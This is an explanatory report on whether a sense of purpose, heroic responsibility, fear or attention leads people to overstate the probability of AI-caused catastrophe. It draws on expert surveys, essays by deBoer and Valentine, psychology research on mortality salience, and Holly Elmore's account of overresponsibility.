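# Do meaning, moral heroism and attention bias high estimates of AI risk?

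## What is the charge against people who give high estimates of AI risk?

Some of the people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, such as humanity losing control of its future. Many of them give a probability for this, known as their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". People's stated values range from zero to above 99%. Most of the argument over these numbers is about how capable AI will become and whether anyone will be able to control it, but some is about the people who give the numbers and what they get out of giving high ones.

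In 2024 the American essayist Freddie deBoer made that personal argument bluntly in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. His targets were the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others who expect AI to overturn civilisation within their own lifetimes. DeBoer thinks such claims are improbable because one lifetime is a tiny part of human history. He suspects that people who make them want to live through momentous years "because they think they themselves are important, or want to be", and he suggests they consider how far their picture of the future rests on that wish. He names, among others, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

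That list is strange for an attack on alarm, because Kurzweil expects AI to go wonderfully. An AI that cures every disease would satisfy a need to live in important times just as well as one that kills everybody. DeBoer's suspicion could therefore explain why someone overestimates how much AI will change, but not why they expect the change to be bad. To explain an inflated p(doom), a critic needs to identify rewards tied specifically to danger. The usual candidates are the role of rescuer, the audience that a warning draws, standing among people who share the worry, and grants for working on it.

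The general argument, called here the self-interest critique, is that a conclusion deserves less trust because it benefits the person who draws it. People also have non-financial stakes in a belief, which are whatever they gain or lose from it apart from income, such as purpose, moral standing, attention and status. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, admits that he long avoided the subject because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities he would rather not have. A stake like his pushes people towards a low estimate, or towards never forming one.

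In this report, a pessimist is anyone whose p(doom) is about 10% or more, whatever their temperament or policy views. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Someone with a p(doom) of 2% can favour that too, if they think a 2% risk is far too high.

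### How far apart the estimates are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest expert probabilities, from a survey in May and June 2026. The institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. The median estimate was 2% if AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if it comes to match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks.

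This differs from p(doom), because the death of a tenth of humanity falls far short of extinction and a permanent loss of control might kill nobody. Medians also don't show how much people disagree. To see the range of opinion, one has to go back to October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About half of them, 1,321 people, answered a general question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and still from 0% to 70% without the most extreme tenth. AI has changed enormously since 2023, so these figures are a poor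 guide to what researchers believe today, but they do show how widely people in one profession could disagree on the same question.

Well-known individuals' estimates are no closer together. The figures below come from Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

| Person | Position | Estimate | Source |
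|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist | 99.9% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 95% | Shendruk |
| Marcus Williams | Researcher at OpenAI | 70% within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50%, with no date given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
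| Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer of deep learning | 20% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% | Shendruk |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% within a decade | Shendruk |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Above 0% | Shendruk |

These people are answering different questions. Some give the probability of extinction only, while others include permanent disempowerment. Some also give a deadline, and Williams attaches a condition. Hubinger's "over 10% within a decade" is a much stronger claim than 10% by the end of the century would be.

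How the question is asked also matters, though perhaps less than one might fear. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group behind the 2023 survey, compares four wordings about extinction or similar outcomes. Three had a median of 5% and the fourth 10%. But Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when an open question asked what worried them most about AI. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about something that is already happening.

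Shendruk, a data journalist, is harsher about estimating the probability of extinction by AI at all. She calls p(doom), as this estimate is known, "a hunch with a percent sign". A forecast of rain is based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of flights. Extinction by AI has no earlier cases, and there is no agreed method for calculating its probability.

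That goes a bit far. The institute's panel gave a number five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress, so its members were at least following reasoning that other people can inspect and dispute. But Shendruk is right that there is no measured frequency to check an estimate against. Someone who wants to arrive at 30%, or at 0.1%, can get there by slightly changing how fast they expect progress to be or by relying on one analogy more than another, and nobody could use data to show the mistake.

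### Three ways a reward could raise the number

Suppose a software engineer called Petra leaves a well-paid job, joins a charity that works on AI risk, and tells an interviewer that her p(doom) is 40%. Suppose also that she would have said 15% if she had the same knowledge but nothing at stake, which nobody could know about a real person.

One explanation for high estimates is motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Petra, a hypothetical example, put the risk from AI at 15% when she applied for a job working on it. Since then, her friendships and sense of purpose have come to depend on the danger being large. She looks for errors in reassuring papers and insights in alarming ones. Three years later she puts the risk at 40% and would bet on it. The rise alone is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because those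 years also brought real news about AI. Her uneven treatment of the papers is better evidence.

Or Petra may never have changed her mind. A selection effect is a pattern produced by who joins, stays in or is heard from a group, without anyone changing their mind. In this version Petra said 40% before she had heard of the charity. A former colleague who thinks the risk is 2% never applied, since the work would have given him no sense of purpose, and another came down to 5% and left for a bank. A visitor who polls the office will get a high average even if everyone in it reasons well. Something like this probably happened at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the audience gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between that figure and the researchers' 16.2% partly to self-selection, along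 with changes in the question and two years of AI progress. (Selection leaves Petra's own 40% untouched. The casualty is the inference from "everyone who works on this is worried" to "there must be a lot to worry about".)

The remaining possibility is that Petra exaggerates. She believes 15%, but the last time she said so on air, the interviewer moved on to another guest, so now she says 40%. An outsider can check for this by comparing her public number with what she tells friends, writes in an anonymous survey, or does with her pension. The little testimony available from inside the AI companies suggests the opposite. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. It is one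 man's account of private conversations, but if it is accurate, those insiders' public statements understate what they believe.

All of these Petras look the same on the day of the interview. A critic who remarks that she *would* say that could mean any of them, and how listeners should respond depends on which. If she has talked herself into 40%, they should discount her number. If the charity simply attracts people like her, they should discount the average estimate in her office and treat her number as they would anyone's. If she is exaggerating, they should find out what she says off the air. DeBoer means motivated reasoning, since he asks where people's understanding of the future comes from and assumes that they believe what they say.

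### Why this differs from the marketing charge

The same articles often include a different accusation, that AI companies promote talk of doom because it helps them sell. On this view, such talk makes their products seem very powerful and distracts people from the harms those products cause now. The science writer Philip Ball argues similarly in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the story on everyone else, and that its leaders imply AI is dangerous precisely because it is the product of their special genius. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that people disagree about whether companies gain from the attention.

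The marketing charge is about companies' commercial interests. It doesn't require anyone to hold a biased belief, since an executive who privately puts p(doom) at zero could run the whole campaign. The self-interest critique also applies to sincere people, including those with nothing to sell to AI users. Yudkowsky's institute has no AI product and he wants nobody to build superhuman AI, so the marketing charge hardly applies to him, but deBoer's question about the need to feel important applies fully.

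So a good answer to one accusation can fail to answer the other. Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies is "not a marketing stunt". If he is right, the fear is sincere, but it could still come from motivated reasoning, which produces sincere beliefs. Ball shifts from one accusation to the other when he says that technology leaders promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves".

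### How often the argument comes up

The argument from motive is familiar, but it seems to be rare when people explain at length what they think about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) comes closest to counting how often it appears. The paper covers almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from the first, in April 2018, to number 493, in March 2026. The interviews typically last two to three hours, and many of the guests are scientists and technologists.

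The work went in stages:

- Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out the host.
- Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke each summary into "reasoning chains", meaning a conclusion together with the premises that support it, including premises the guest left unspoken.
- A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and settled on a final one.
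- The models then grouped chains that relied on the same causal story and counted the speakers behind each story.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains. They accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing that the models had made up.

On existential risk, the method yielded 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. Only one speaker, in one of the 101 chains in the catalogue of optimistic arguments, argued that talk of existential risk stems from status anxiety. The most popular argument in that catalogue, that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence, has ten speakers. The speaker who raised status anxiety argued that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around, that a cleverer machine threatens their status and identity, and that this threat affects how they describe the danger. This differs from deBoer's argument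 because these men fear losing a position, while the people deBoer suspects hope to have one.

More speakers made the opposite accusation. Six argued that complacency and denial are delaying work on safety, partly because researchers find the risks too unsettling to think about clearly. Koçak and colleagues group ordinary complacency with motivated denial, so perhaps fewer than six were alleging a motive. Even so, pessimists on this podcast seem to have questioned their opponents' motives at least as often as their opponents questioned theirs.

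One podcast can't establish how common the argument is elsewhere. A guest who spends three hours with a courteous host has reasons to be polite about absent colleagues, and a model summarizing the conversation as views about AI could easily leave out a passing jibe about somebody's ego. Written polemic is harsher. Bristow and colleagues collected accusations of hype, pseudo-religion and conflicts of interest against people who worry about extinction. They also found people dismissing the critics' concerns about bias and other present harms as mere arguments about status.

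The podcast guests disagree mostly about AI. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic chains of argument and traced each clash to its root. About 40% of the roots concerned what causes what, and another 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned present or past facts, although facts made up nearly 39% of the premises. So the two sides disagree mainly about mechanisms and predictions that no record yet settles, and these are also the questions on which a wish could most easily influence an estimate.

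## Does believing that the world is at stake give people a purpose?

A belief can tempt people only if they get something out of it. In *The Rage of the AI Guy* (2025), DeBoer describes at length what he thinks people get from believing that AI is about to change everything. His account has two main parts.

One motive is unhappiness with modern life. DeBoer thinks people no longer share any idea of how an ordinary life can be noble, and that they have stopped believing gradual improvement is possible because institutions are stuck. So they hope for something that will sweep the present world away. He says they are really asking, "take this weight from off of me", and he lists what they want to be rid of, from pointless meetings, student loans and the drive home through traffic to illness, ageing and death.

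Consciousness is the other part of deBoer's explanation. Everyone experiences the world from the middle of it, and he thinks this makes it hard to accept that one's own time is nothing special. He doesn't treat this difficulty as a character flaw, and says he has to remind himself too. (His argument from the length of human history is separate and concerns probability.) Someone who feels trapped in an ordinary life and can't help feeling like its main character will like a story in which ordinary life ends while they are there to see it.

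DeBoer's evidence comes mostly from reading other writers. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a long and careful post about screening embryos for disease, then wondered near the end whether anyone would still be getting type 2 diabetes in 2070. DeBoer was struck by how suddenly the rigour disappeared. He also discusses the political writer Yascha Mounk, who had criticised the essayist Jia Tolentino for her indifference to AI. DeBoer thinks people who were confident in a forecast would mind less when others doubted it, so he takes anger at doubters as a sign that the forecast meets an emotional need.

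Anger at public indifference is poor evidence of that, because anyone who expects a disaster and thinks indifference makes it more likely has an obvious reason to be angry. Inferring people's motives from their writing is also unreliable. DeBoer guessed at a private reason for Mounk's defensiveness, Mounk denied the fact the guess relied on, and deBoer added a note accepting the denial.

As in his 2024 essay, deBoer is writing about people who expect utopia as well as those who expect extermination. His first pillar, the wish to be delivered from ordinary life, fits the utopians much better, since few people would call being killed by an AI deliverance. His second, the tendency to feel central to history, fits both groups, but by his own account everybody has it, so it can't explain why one person puts the risk at 99% and another at zero. He would need to show that pessimists feel unusually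 central to history, or unusually unhappy with ordinary life, and he offers no measurements of either.

Events have also overtaken what the essay says about AI itself. DeBoer wrote that language models cannot reason and that their abilities were mostly tricks. By late 2026 such models were doing original mathematics and long programming jobs. This weakens his psychology a little, because he looks for an emotional cause partly on the ground that the evidence can't account for people's excitement. The more AI can do, the less of that excitement is left for emotion to explain. (Whether AI will kill anyone is a further question.)

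### Fear that began somewhere else

A writer who goes by Valentine makes a more personal version of the argument, drawing on fear he once felt himself. In 2011 he joined the community around LessWrong, an online forum founded by Yudkowsky where people have argued about AI risk for many years. When his alarm was at its height, he says, even the way his colleagues dealt with garbage at their workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. He often found this thrilling, but at other times he collapsed into despair.

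DeBoer ends his essay by observing that even in the age of AI somebody has to take out the trash. For Valentine, that chore had become part of saving the world, which is about as clear as first-person evidence gets that believing the world is at stake can give people a purpose.

In a 2022 post, Valentine argued that many frightened readers were using their worry about AI to distract themselves from an older pain, much as a drinker uses alcohol. He wrote that someone whose heart is pounding over a threat they can't affect in the next few minutes is not seeing their situation accurately. He advised these readers to pay attention to their bodies and face the pain directly, though he also said that the danger from AI might be real.

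Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, is gentler and explains more of the mechanism. He starts with his father's theory that people cannot bear to face the fact that they will die, so they turn plausible problems into the end of the world. Valentine is not sure that death explains all of it, and suggests distress in infancy as another source. In his account, a baby suffers before it has any idea of people, objects or time. It cannot remember the suffering as an event, so the suffering becomes part of how the world feels. When the adult later comes across a real danger, describing it becomes a way of crying for help.

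Other people with the same history reply that yes, it's terrifying. That feels a little like being comforted, but it doesn't address the original pain, so next time the person describes the danger in darker terms. This way, someone could come to choose what they believe and say about AI for its effect on listeners without ever noticing. Valentine offers this as one plausible example of what might be happening, but says he isn't sure it is. He proposes the start of 2028 as a time for the community to stop and reconsider.

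Valentine's most telling evidence is a story about himself. At a retreat in about 2015, he was explaining to a facilitator how humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator said he didn't follow everything but that Valentine seemed upset. He offered Valentine a hug, and Valentine began to cry.

Nate Showell, who commented on the 2025 post, instead thinks people can use the apocalypse as an excuse to avoid small, unpleasant jobs that they could actually do. Overdue bills and dirty dishes hardly matter if the world is about to end, and people can congratulate themselves on their courage in facing the truth. This is almost the opposite of acquiring a purpose. It would also favour different estimates, because the best excuse is a disaster that is near and unavoidable, while someone who wants a purpose needs some chance of preventing it.

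Valentine's 2022 post drew many objections. One reader, who posts as gjm, thought it plausible that old pain drives some people's terror of AI, and would have welcomed a post that claimed only that. He objected that the post treated all such terror as illusion, when people can be afraid for more than one reason. Another critic found it hard to believe that childhood trauma had distorted the judgement of a wide range of accomplished researchers on this subject but not on others where results can be checked.

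Some readers also said that the description didn't fit them. One who thinks doom before 2030 "pretty plausible" told Valentine that they naturally drift towards calm until a new announcement from an AI company makes them check again whether they were too optimistic. Another commenter guessed that Valentine's model is basically right about a majority of the people involved in AI safety and basically wrong about the rest, but gave no count.

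The most useful testimony came from a reader of the 2022 post who said it described how he used to operate. He agreed that calming down was good advice. His fear had gone, but he still thought AI might kill everyone. So at least one person kept the belief without the fear, though fear may have helped draw him to it originally.

Valentine's mechanism depends on distress in infancy that people can't remember, so asking them about it can't settle whether he is right. He admits that his account would be hard to disprove, which is a reason to give it little weight as an explanation of any particular person, even if it describes Valentine himself well.

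### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists have studied the needs that deBoer and Valentine describe, but mostly in connection with other subjects. None of the research below measured anyone's p(doom).

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argues that people need to feel that they matter. When failure or humiliation takes that feeling away, they become more open to a cause that promises to restore it. He calls this the quest for significance, and developed the idea largely to explain violent extremism. In 2017 he, Katarzyna Jaśko and Gary LaFree analysed records of about 1,500 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Those who had suffered setbacks at work or in their relationships were more likely to have used violence.

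This tells us little about AI pessimists. Everyone in the data was already an extremist, and the analysis compared violent with non-violent offenders, so it doesn't show that a loss of significance leads people to expect a catastrophe. Bengio and Hubinger also don't seem to have lacked recognition. Kruglanski's theory also covers people who have lost nothing but see a chance to matter more, which is closer to what deBoer suspects. But because the theory covers both humiliated and successful people, testing it requires an independent measure of who is seeking significance, and nobody appears to have applied one to people who worry about AI.

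The idea that fear of death lies behind other beliefs has a much larger literature. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay from the same circle, describes LessWrong as "driven by the age-old quest to defeat death". Psychologists call the general idea terror management theory. According to this theory, people cope with knowing that they will die by clinging to things that will outlast them, such as a nation, a religion or a set of values.

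In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone rates an essay that praises or criticises their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly. Studies published up to 2010 found a large average effect, with a standardised difference of about 0.82.

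Then 21 laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments, first published in 1994, with 2,220 participants. This project, Many Labs 4, was meant to test whether replications work better when the original researchers help design them. It couldn't answer that, because the effect failed to appear with or without their help. The overall difference was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports many defensible analyses of the data, most of which gave evidence against the effect.

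Smaller replications have also failed. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two experiments, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 in the United States. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports more failures.

Reminders of death may only strengthen whichever social norm people have in mind at the time. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, pooled 64 results on this idea and found an average effect of 0.34. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings and researchers' freedom to choose flattering analyses, the estimates fell to between −0.36 and 0.15.

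Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people at 22 laboratories in 11 countries and confirmed a narrower claim, that a reminder of death makes thoughts of death come to mind more readily, especially straight afterwards. This is far from showing that such thoughts distort people's judgement of AI.

Even if the evidence for the theory were stronger, it would not clearly support Valentine's father. According to the theory, people manage their fear of death by attaching themselves to things that will outlive them, and human extinction would destroy nearly all of those things. So one might expect someone who is afraid of death to resist the idea of extinction.

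PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment that fits this reading. Researchers gave 80 people an article predicting the end of the world, after prompting some of them to think about symbolic immortality, which usually means living on through one's work or descendants. Among participants who believed strongly in an immortal soul, those who had received the prompt were less inclined to agree with the article. People may find the end of the world easier to accept when they aren't thinking about what they would lose. This is suggestive at most, given the sample size and the field's replication record.

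The research closest to the subject is *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues. They used six pilot studies, with 2,079 participants, to develop a questionnaire about the end of the world. It asks:

- how near the end feels
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or some other supernatural force will cause it
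- how much influence the respondent has over it
- whether it will be good or bad.

The researchers then surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third expected the world to end within their lifetime. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global risk to read about. The participant then judged how severe it was and whether it justified extreme measures, such as martial law.

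According to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), AI came up only as an example of technological risk, alongside disinformation. If the five groups were roughly equal in size, about 280 people judged a category that included AI, and none of them judged AI alone.

People who felt that the end was near rated their assigned risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. This held when Billet's team controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories. We can't tell from a single survey whether a vague sense of ending led people to overrate particular dangers, or whether they had noticed serious dangers and sensibly concluded that the end might be near.

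Billet told DW that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow it, can tolerate threats that distress others. He thinks such beliefs help people cope with an uncertain world. But the comfort depends on both beliefs, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone does not expect a utopia afterwards. The non-religious respondents probably resemble AI pessimists most. Petrova reports that they did not see the end as a good thing and felt it was further off than the religious respondents did. Billet's comment is also about how calmly people bear a threat, not how likely they think it is.

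### When the belief takes purpose away

For some people the belief is only a loss. The forum essay *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares it to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everybody has the illness. Its author grew up religious, lost that faith, and came to expect that technology would let people live for thousands of years. Now the author expects to die fairly soon, along with everyone else, and can't take comfort in believing that the people and things they care about will continue. The author had recently become a parent, and doubts that the child will reach adolescence.

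This is hard to reconcile with Valentine's father's theory that people worry about the end of the world to avoid thinking about their own death. Here, worrying about AI made the author think about death after years of expecting not to die.

The belief can also disrupt people's plans. Valentine says he hears people in the community say there is no point in saving for retirement and question whether it is ethical to have children who may not live to grow up. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse similarly discourages young people from having children and even from tackling climate change, though his survey did not measure this.

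Believing that the world is at stake can give people so much purpose that everything else in their lives looks like a waste. One long-standing member of the LessWrong community had talked with a few hundred people as they came to take extreme AI scenarios seriously. She guessed that the process often disrupted their lives more than losing a childhood religion would have. Some stopped feeling entitled to rest or to spend an afternoon with friends. One worry was whether it was still all right to buy hot cocoa, now that there was something important to do with the money.

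Yudkowsky denies that he gets any sense of personal importance from believing that the world is at stake. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he says that when journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, he usually credits a distaste for drama and "remembering that it's not about me". People are poor judges of their own vanity, so his denial is weak evidence, about as weak as a stranger's guess that he is vain.

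A painful belief can still be the product of bias, because the pain itself can push an estimate up. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes how this happens. Uncertainty is hard to live with, and the author feels a pull to raise their own p(doom) just to settle the matter. Bad news also hurts less when one already expects the worst. And depression makes every prediction gloomier, so someone whom the belief has depressed may come to believe it more strongly. The author tries to resist these pressures and still gives a 3% or 5% chance that things turn out well. None of these pressures involves a sense of purpose, so a critic who looks only for the rewards of holding the belief would miss them.

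The same essay does mention a reward, the satisfaction of living virtuously in bad times by continuing to try. A younger reader of the forum similarly described finding a reward after a bad period. At 21 they read an essay by Yudkowsky on why AI would probably kill everyone, then spent nearly a year burned out and weeping at night. At 24 they were working on AI safety and called their life deeply rewarding. The reward came too late to explain why they first believed Yudkowsky, though it may make the belief harder to give up now.

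## Does wanting to save the world inflate estimates of the danger?

Yudkowsky's best-known description of a rescuer's duty is in his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a retelling of J. K. Rowling's story that brought some of its readers to LessWrong. In chapter 75, bullies have beaten up a girl, and Hermione thinks she has done her duty because she told a teacher. Harry tells her that, for a heroine, "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He says a heroine can't hand a problem over to someone else, and that following the rules or trying her best is no excuse if the bullying goes on.

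Harry calls this heroic responsibility. LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* defines it as a duty to get the job done whatever it takes, without leaving any part of it to others. One member of the forum gave E. D. Morel as a real example. Morel worked for a British shipping company in the 1890s and noticed that its ships took guns and manacles to the Congo and brought back rubber. Without being asked to look into it, he worked out that armed men were taking the rubber by force and made it his mission to stop them.

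Readers argued about the word "fault". HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) quotes a reply from a Reddit thread that Yudkowsky had endorsed for its replies. The reply's writer defined responsibility as "what you are willing to do about it", whoever was to blame. A LessWrong reader objected that Harry still seems to be grading himself, and that nobody could pass if any failure makes him a bad boy.

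Neither reading of heroic responsibility concerns how likely a disaster is. Hannah had already been hurt, and the ships were already sailing to the Congo. An AI catastrophe would be in the future, so the importance of the rescuer's work depends on an estimate of the risk. Someone who wants that work to be important has a reason to raise the estimate.

### What a rescuer gains from a bigger danger

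Suppose Petra works for a charity that would remove one thousandth of whatever risk there is. If the risk is 15%, the charity lowers it by 0.015 percentage points. If it is 40%, the same work lowers it by 0.04 points, so Petra matters almost three times as much. The larger figure also makes it easier for her to justify the salary she gave up and the weekends she works.

Harry's rule could bias Petra in another way. If she has trained herself to distrust any conclusion that would let her go home, such as "Perhaps AI isn't that dangerous", she may check reassuring arguments more harshly than alarming ones. She may do this even though she would love the danger to be small, since a high estimate is dreadful to live with if every bad outcome will be her fault. Gowers avoided the whole subject for a milder version of that reason.

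The calculation also changes if Petra's work gets harder as the situation gets worse. Suppose she can reduce the odds of catastrophe by 1%, whatever they are. This lowers the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point if p(doom) is 50%, about a twentieth of a point if it is 5% or 95%, and about one two-hundredth of a point if it is 99.5%. On these assumptions, someone who wants to save the world should hope for a p(doom) of about 50%, since her work would make almost no difference if doom were nearly certain.

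One reader of Yudkowsky's December 2025 essay on staying sane wanted to help persuade the public that AI is dangerous, but said they wouldn't bother if the chance of death were truly 99.5%. If they believed that, they said, they would accept the end instead of fighting it. So wanting to be a rescuer might help explain why someone says 40% instead of 15%, but it's a poor explanation for the highest estimates.

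A heroic attitude also doesn't come with any particular view of AI. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, points out that villains have it too. People who campaign for more housing have it, and so do the neighbours who will do whatever it takes to block it. Some people have founded AI companies in the same spirit. Each presumably thinks something important depends on their efforts, but they disagree about what it is.

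### What happened to people who took it all on

One LessWrong commenter had been working on AI risk but was not, in their words, "owning the whole problem". People around them encouraged them to take on more, and they later felt very bad about having accepted responsibilities they couldn't meet. They also worried that their blog posts criticizing the community might lead to the destruction of the world, and that this would be their fault. At one point they concluded that they must have evil intentions, since horrible things kept happening.

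Another commenter suspected that the people around the first commenter had pushed them to that conclusion. The first commenter thought their own personality was probably part of it too, and also named a factual mistake, which was overestimating their control over other people. Nothing in their account suggests that their estimate of the danger from AI went up.

Holly Elmore has made the same mistake. She runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI. In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, she describes being angry with herself for failing to make people see that they shouldn't build superintelligence, because some part of her believes she ought to be able to. This belief feels like compassion and duty, she writes, "but it's actually a delusion of omnipotence". She finds the delusion seductive because it makes victory seem achievable.

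When she gives up wanting to be the rescuer, she usually cries, because everyone she is trying to protect could die even if she does her best. A few minutes later she feels at peace and can keep working. If other activists are like her, wanting to be the rescuer makes them think the world is easier to save, which is nearly the opposite of what the self-interest critique predicts.

A critic of heroic responsibility described a similar error in an online discussion among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The critic argued that a hundred people could solve a problem by each solving 1% of it, but if each attempts the whole problem, each may solve only 0.01%, leaving 99% unsolved. The critic also thought that such people talk themselves into long shots by believing that a plan has a 1% chance of working when the real figure is more like 0.0001%.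 The person whose talk had started the discussion replied that people do far more harm by taking too little responsibility, and that this harm is harder to see because it comes from inaction.

In all three accounts, people overrate what they can achieve. Elmore says newcomers to PauseAI US often lose patience with protests, which take years of cooperation to build up, and would rather believe that one viral video could change everyone's mind. She also suspects that many people she knows repeat that there are three years left because it limits how long they have to keep going before they have either won or died. That motive could distort forecasts about AI.

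Here the strain of being a rescuer could push an estimate up, since someone who expects a catastrophe sooner also gives it a higher chance of happening within any given period. But Elmore says she is reading between the lines. When a commenter asked whether nobody should prepare for very fast progress, she asked whether these people were really preparing or just panicking.

### A number that rose with fear

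Elmore has also explained publicly why her own estimate rose. In 2023 she put the chance of the worst outcomes (extinction, the collapse of society and suffering on an enormous scale) at something like 20–40%. She gave another 40–50% to outcomes that were very bad but less final, such as mass unemployment or AI-enabled authoritarian rule. In a later forum post, her figure for the worst outcomes was more like 60%, "by my feels".

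She attributes some of the rise to advances in AI and political events, but says the main reason is that she had felt scared and powerless about AI every day in between. She also asks how the same thing could *not* be happening to people who have lived with that fear for longer.

Elmore's admission is unusually good evidence that emotion can raise a person's p(doom), because she is a pessimist who leads a campaign and had nothing obvious to gain by making it. But it is one person's account of her own mind, and it describes a subjective sense of doom, not a calculation. Elsewhere in the post she says she acts on a lower, more realistic number.

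Even if fear caused the entire increase in her estimate, removing it would only take her back to 20–40%, which is still pessimistic. The bias she describes is also a poor match for the critique that wanting to save the world inflates estimates, because it didn't come from anything she wanted. She had felt powerless, which a would-be rescuer wouldn't want, and she thinks the inflated alarm harms her cause by burning activists out and making them sound like street preachers shouting about the apocalypse.

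### Who needs a catastrophe to be certain?

Elmore suspects a different motive in people whose estimates are above 90%. She thinks many long-standing members of the AI safety community are strong libertarians, who believe that governments should hardly ever stop people from building things and that new technology is nearly always good. Someone with those principles could support restrictions on AI if it were almost certain to kill everyone, but not if it were merely likely to do a lot of harm. She says some of them may therefore have raised their estimates until they could justify regulation under their own principles.

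She doesn't share those politics and thinks a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough reason to pause AI. She thinks differences in p(doom) above that level rarely affect what anyone should do. She compares AI with food, where few people think the government shouldn't inspect kitchens just because a sandwich from a dirty one probably won't poison whoever eats it.

Suppose Petra agrees with Elmore and would support a pause at any risk above 5%. She could already support one when her estimate was 15%, so she didn't need to raise it to 40% to justify a pause. Her colleague Tom would accept a pause only if the risk were above 90%, and his honest estimate is 60%. He is terrified of AI and wants somebody to stop it, but he can't support a pause at 60% without breaking his principles. He could give up those principles or raise his estimate above 90%. Only people like Tom, whose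 honest estimate is below their own threshold, have this reason to inflate their estimates.

If Elmore is right, libertarians who support a pause should give higher estimates than other supporters. But selection would produce the same pattern even if nobody inflated anything, because a libertarian who honestly says 60% never joins the campaign, while one who honestly says 95% does. To tell inflation from selection, one would need to know whether people's estimates rose *after* they began to want regulation. Tom also has a third option, which is to decide that the risk is only 10% and stop worrying.

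A commenter who had spent several years around AI safety, mostly outside the San Francisco Bay Area, didn't recognise Elmore's description at all. They had often heard people say that even a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe justified taking AI very seriously. But they had never heard anyone argue on libertarian grounds that a 10–25% risk wasn't worth addressing, and they found no one who did in a few minutes of searching, though they admitted that such an argument was hard to search for.

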